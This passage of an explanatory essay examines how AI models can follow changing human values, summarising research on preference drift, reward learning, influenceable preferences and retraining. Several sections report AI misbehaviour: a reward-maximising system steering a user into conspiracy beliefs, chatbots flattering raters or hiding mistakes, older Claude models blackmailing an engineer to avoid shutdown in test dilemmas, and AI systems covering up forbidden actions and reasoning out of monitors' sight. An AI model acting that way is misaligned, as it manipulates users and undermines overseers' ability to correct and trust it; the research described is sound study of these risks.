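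The weakest part of the graded answer is that it excuses companies when removal is costly, which rewards them for making removal difficult. A regulator could address this by comparing what a company built with what a careful developer would have built at the time, and by reopening old refusals as methods improve, which CNIL has warned companies to expect.

The translator who withdrew because a chatbot was taking her customers would get little from any of this. The company would stop training on her work, but the existing model would keep competing with her, probably until the company replaced it. If the company told her plainly that this could happen, she took that risk when she agreed. If it described the training as a way to "improve our services", she has a much better case for compensation, because she never had the chance to refuse what the company actually did with her work.

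## Can a trained model keep up when people's values change?

A developer can train a model on newer judgements but can't easily tell which older ones people still hold. People often answer the same moral question differently a few days apart, and their answers alone don't show whether they changed their minds or stopped concentrating. A chatbot can also influence the preferences that its developer later trains it to follow. Several remedies have done well in tests, though mostly with simulated changes of mind.

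### How human judgements get into a model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a system with three parts:

1. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with.

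The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that people's choices depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal reward scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Direct preference optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues adapted for unlearning, does not train a separate reward model but assumes the same relationship between scores and preferences.

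The formula does not account for when each comparison was made. Suppose that in 2024 raters liked a chatbot that told returning users it had missed them, but by 2026 they find this manipulative. If the developer has 800 comparisons from 2024 and 200 from 2026, the best fit to all 1,000 is that people prefer the greeting 80% of the time, although none of the 2026 raters do. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary methods treat such a change as noise.

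People usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that such ratings can mislead when the consequences of advice come later. Someone might like a chatbot's confident advice to quit her job, then think much less of it a month later.

The wording of a question can affect the preference it is supposed to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the two descriptions meant the same thing.

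### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how steady people's moral judgements are. They described two kidney patients and asked members of the public which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes.

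The study had five sessions over up to two weeks, and participants judged 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer 6–20% of the time when they saw the same pair of patients again. They did so least often when almost everything favoured one patient, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

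Much of this change over two weeks probably isn't a change in values, since the figure includes people who gave two different answers in the same session. To look for deeper changes, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart matched less closely, which random slips alone wouldn't produce, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

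The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable with the 147 for whom both were stable. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices.

Some of that gap is unavoidable. If someone picks patient A four times out of five, even the best prediction will be wrong one time in five. Predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as time passed, which is a better sign of real drift. The decline appeared with models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, though the result for the second fell just short of statistical significance.

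A developer would still have to decide which changes to follow. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' features in later sessions. Their earlier answers are the better guide if they were getting tired, but their later answers are better if practice had shown them what they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons.

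### When the assistant changes what its user wants

So far, people have changed their minds independently of the AI. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when the AI can cause the change. Their model describes the world by a state s and the person's state of mind by θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the AI takes an action a, both can change:

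T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = probability of moving to s′ and θ′

Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, which measures how good an action is by the person's standards at that time. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only one reward function, so "the best behaviour" has a clear meaning. With several, the best behaviour by one standard can be terrible by another, so someone has to choose which standard to use.

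In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total after n steps is:

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

From the third step onwards, a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment does better by converting him, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time already have roughly this objective.

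The result depends on which Bob does the rating. After three steps, the totals are:

| Who rates all three steps | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. The numbers in Bob's case could also apply to a piano teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves all the later ones, so they don't establish that the original Bob should decide, even though that may seem obvious.

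Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give an AI:

| Objective | Whose standard counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every objection made before the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
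| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still permit bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Permits quick manipulation such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
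| Privileged reward | One standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each with a veto | Often permits only doing nothing |

Under ParetoUD, the AI may do something only if every reachable version of the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no AI. Among the policies that pass, it looks for one where no version could be made better off without making another worse off. This protects Bob, whose original self would veto the conspiracy theories, and it would also stop the piano teacher.

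The other rules fail because they let some versions of a person overrule others or leave out the others' objections. Even following the person's original wishes can lead them into a situation they hate. In a variation on Parfit's poet, Derek dreams of writing poetry, and an assistant that serves this ambition keeps him writing after he has come to loathe it.

These examples prove that each rule can fail, but not that it usually will or that nobody could find a better ninth rule. In them, the AI also knows exactly what each version of the person wants, so real cases would be harder. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

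Standard chatbot training resembles the final-reward objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by flattering the raters or hiding a mistake. Collecting new ratings doesn't necessarily correct this, because once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will tell the developer he wants more of them.

### Could assistants hold people to their old values?

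Personal assistants that remember their users could also slow down changes that would have happened without them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would best suit current social conditions. For a single user, at each step:

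change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her, w is how quickly she adapts to the world around her, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If social conditions move at a steady speed v, she ends up behind them by:

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the default settings (α and λ of 0.1, w of 0.05), the lag is 40 steps' worth of social change, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24, so an assistant that updates quickly adds much less lag.

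The user may not notice the problem. Under the default settings, the assistant is only ten steps behind her, no matter how strongly it pulls on her. She keeps using it because it seems to understand her, while both of them fall behind everyone else's circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery makes it harder to escape.

They also consider what happens when laws and institutions respond to people's values. If people cling to old values, institutions change more slowly, which gives people less to adapt to. If institutions respond to the public as quickly as people adapt to institutions, then by the researchers' formula, social change would run at half the speed of the outside forces driving it, such as new technology, and the default assistant would reduce that to a third. They call this "double stagnation".

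The direction of these results follows largely from the assumptions. The equations make the assistant pull people towards their past, so a stronger pull is bound to increase the lag. The model contains no human data, and not all the evidence the researchers cite for AI influence shows AI pulling people towards their past. In one experiment, short conversations with an AI moved people away from their earlier beliefs, the reverse of Bob's story. Their belief in conspiracy theories fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

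The model also assumes that keeping up with social conditions is good for people, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting them is sometimes morally necessary. The same assumption weakens their proposed solution, an assistant that reduces its influence whenever the user's values fall behind, because the assistant would need a way to determine which values the user should have adopted.

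Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences and want developers to govern how. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. These layers describe the problem better than a single list of likes, since finding a new favourite drink is very different from losing one's faith. The aim of their "constructive alignment" is for preferences to develop from good information, without manipulation, and in ways that people endorse on reflection.

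But it gives developers a great deal of authority over what people come to want. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately. Those institutions usually answer to voters or parents, whereas a chatbot company makes money when people keep using its product.

### Giving old judgements less weight

The simplest remedy for outdated ratings is to let them fade. Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's effect on training by a discount γ for every step of its age:

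weight = γ^age

They used a γ of 0.95 in some of their tests. If each step were a month, a two-year-old judgement would count about 29% as much as a new one (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29).

Suppose the developer has collected equal numbers of ratings in each of 100 months, and opinion on the "I missed you" greeting reversed 20 months ago. Without a discount, 80% of the evidence favours the greeting. With a γ of 0.95, that older evidence makes up only about 35% of the total weight, so the newer view outweighs it. But the discount also reduces the combined weight of all 100 months to that of about 20 months of new ratings, even on questions where nobody changed their mind.

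Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. To simulate a sudden change, they labelled older comparisons with one reward model and newer ones with another. When most preferences had flipped shortly before the end of the data, the discount improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. In another test, they gradually blended survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Models trained with the discount predicted the final answers more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. The discount did not hurt performance when preferences stayed the same.

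Simply adding the date to each prompt hardly helped, so the model didn't work out for itself that newer answers should count for more.

These results are useful, but the researchers knew when the simulated preferences had changed, and in one set of tests they used that date to set the discount. A developer would have to guess the date. Discounting older data would also make the model fit noise if recent raters were merely tired, and it would favour whatever the current chatbot had persuaded them to like.

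A more selective method keeps the judgements that are still good. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes software that picks the best answer for each user from those written by several language models. The software records how certain it is about different aspects of people's tastes. When a prediction is surprisingly wrong, it becomes less certain about the aspects involved and starts trying alternatives. If a user starts wanting longer answers but still cares about accuracy, the software doesn't have to relearn the preference for accuracy.

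They tested it with data from 1,500 people and 21 language models, again with simulated changes. Under moderate drift, it scored 4 points higher than always choosing the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A version that never updated did worse than choosing at random. The software is tiny and doesn't change the language models' weights, so it needs little compute. But it can only choose among answers the models already write.

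An assistant can keep track of one person's changing tastes in a written memory. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that add, use and replace entries about what their user likes, such as a favourite drink. This is the easiest case, because the entries are separate from the model's weights and the user can correct them.

### Retraining and rewriting the rules

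A developer can also repeat the last stages of training every few months, which costs far less than repeating pre-training.

Deciding what to keep is harder. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, explains that developers usually want a model to retain old facts but may need it to drop old values. Some methods balance new training against the stability of the model's earlier behaviour. This keeps the model from forgetting how to be polite, but could just as easily preserve a preference that people have abandoned. The survey also raises the question of whether general safety rules should override newer local preferences, and suggests that a single average is inadequate when cultures disagree.

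Written principles make some choices about a model's behavior visible. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document that sets out how it should behave. If people came to object to chatbots greeting them with "I missed you", the company could add a sentence about it, and outsiders could argue over the wording. If a model learned the greeting from a million comparisons between responses, nobody could read them all and find the ones responsible.

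A constitution can also cause lock-in. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of values chosen by the developer, which draws every user towards the same point. This erodes differences between communities even if their members have little influence on one another. They suggest principles that vary with context, but the developer would still have to decide which variations to allow.

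### Does new training change a model's values broadly?

Editing a document doesn't change the model until the developer trains on it, and that training may only affect situations like those in the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some older Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

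The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases close to the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate audits of other situations.

Training worked better when a person in the examples faced the dilemma and Claude helped them think it through. Three million tokens of these examples matched the results of a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although this material looked nothing like the test.

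This is encouraging for written principles, since explanations seem to generalize further than examples. But Anthropic was teaching values it had always wanted Claude to have, and replacing an established value may be harder. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on one constitution, reverse a principle, train the model again, and then check whether it still follows the old principle in situations very different from the new training examples.

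Kutasov and colleagues also think the models misbehaved because safety training hadn't covered some situations, and in those the models fell back on patterns from pre-training. If so, outdated attitudes could return the same way. The pre-training text contains decades of writing, and a few thousand new examples may not cover every situation where the older attitudes apply.

Serious misbehaviour continues, though. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of research at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Checking how far new training has spread is also becoming harder. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may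 not show whether a new principle had any effect.

### Is this the same problem as withdrawn consent?

In both problems, old data keeps its influence. If the developer deletes every rating from 2024, the existing model will still tell people it missed them, just as deleting the 200 chats leaves the May model unchanged. The influence can also pass to later models.

Both kinds of update are also hard to verify. A model can pass a test of its new values and still act on the old ones elsewhere, much as unlearned models reproduced "forgotten" details after a little more training. Someone checking a withdrawal at least has a clear standard in the retrained reference, even if it is too expensive to build. Changed values have no such standard, because retraining without the 2024 ratings would show how the model behaves without them but not what people want now.

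The likeness weakens further when the developer has to decide what to remove. The company can list the user's 200 chats if it can still find them, but it can't list every source of the model's belief that a friendly chatbot should say it missed someone. The model could have learned this from ratings, novels, film scripts, customer service manuals or another chatbot. It also learned things that people still value, such as kindness, from many of the same sources. Even if the developer could remove the belief perfectly, it would have to teach the model something new in its place.

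The user could take back her own permission without persuading anyone that she was right, but nobody can withdraw a social value on everyone else's behalf. If 60% of people now dislike the greeting, the other 40% may still enjoy it, and the developer has to choose between them, offer both options or let some public process decide. Only personal preferences can be treated much like withdrawn consent. If the user tells her own assistant to stop saying it missed her, her request should be enough.

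People also don't tell the company when their values change. When a user withdraws consent, the company knows the date and can sort its training runs into those before and after it. But it has to infer a change in values from ratings that are noisy even over two weeks.

The biggest difference is how much the model contributes to the change in preferences. The May model probably had little to do with the user's decision to withdraw her chats. But if it tells millions of people every day that it missed them, some may grow to like the greeting. They would then honestly rate it highly, which would give the developer new evidence for keeping it.
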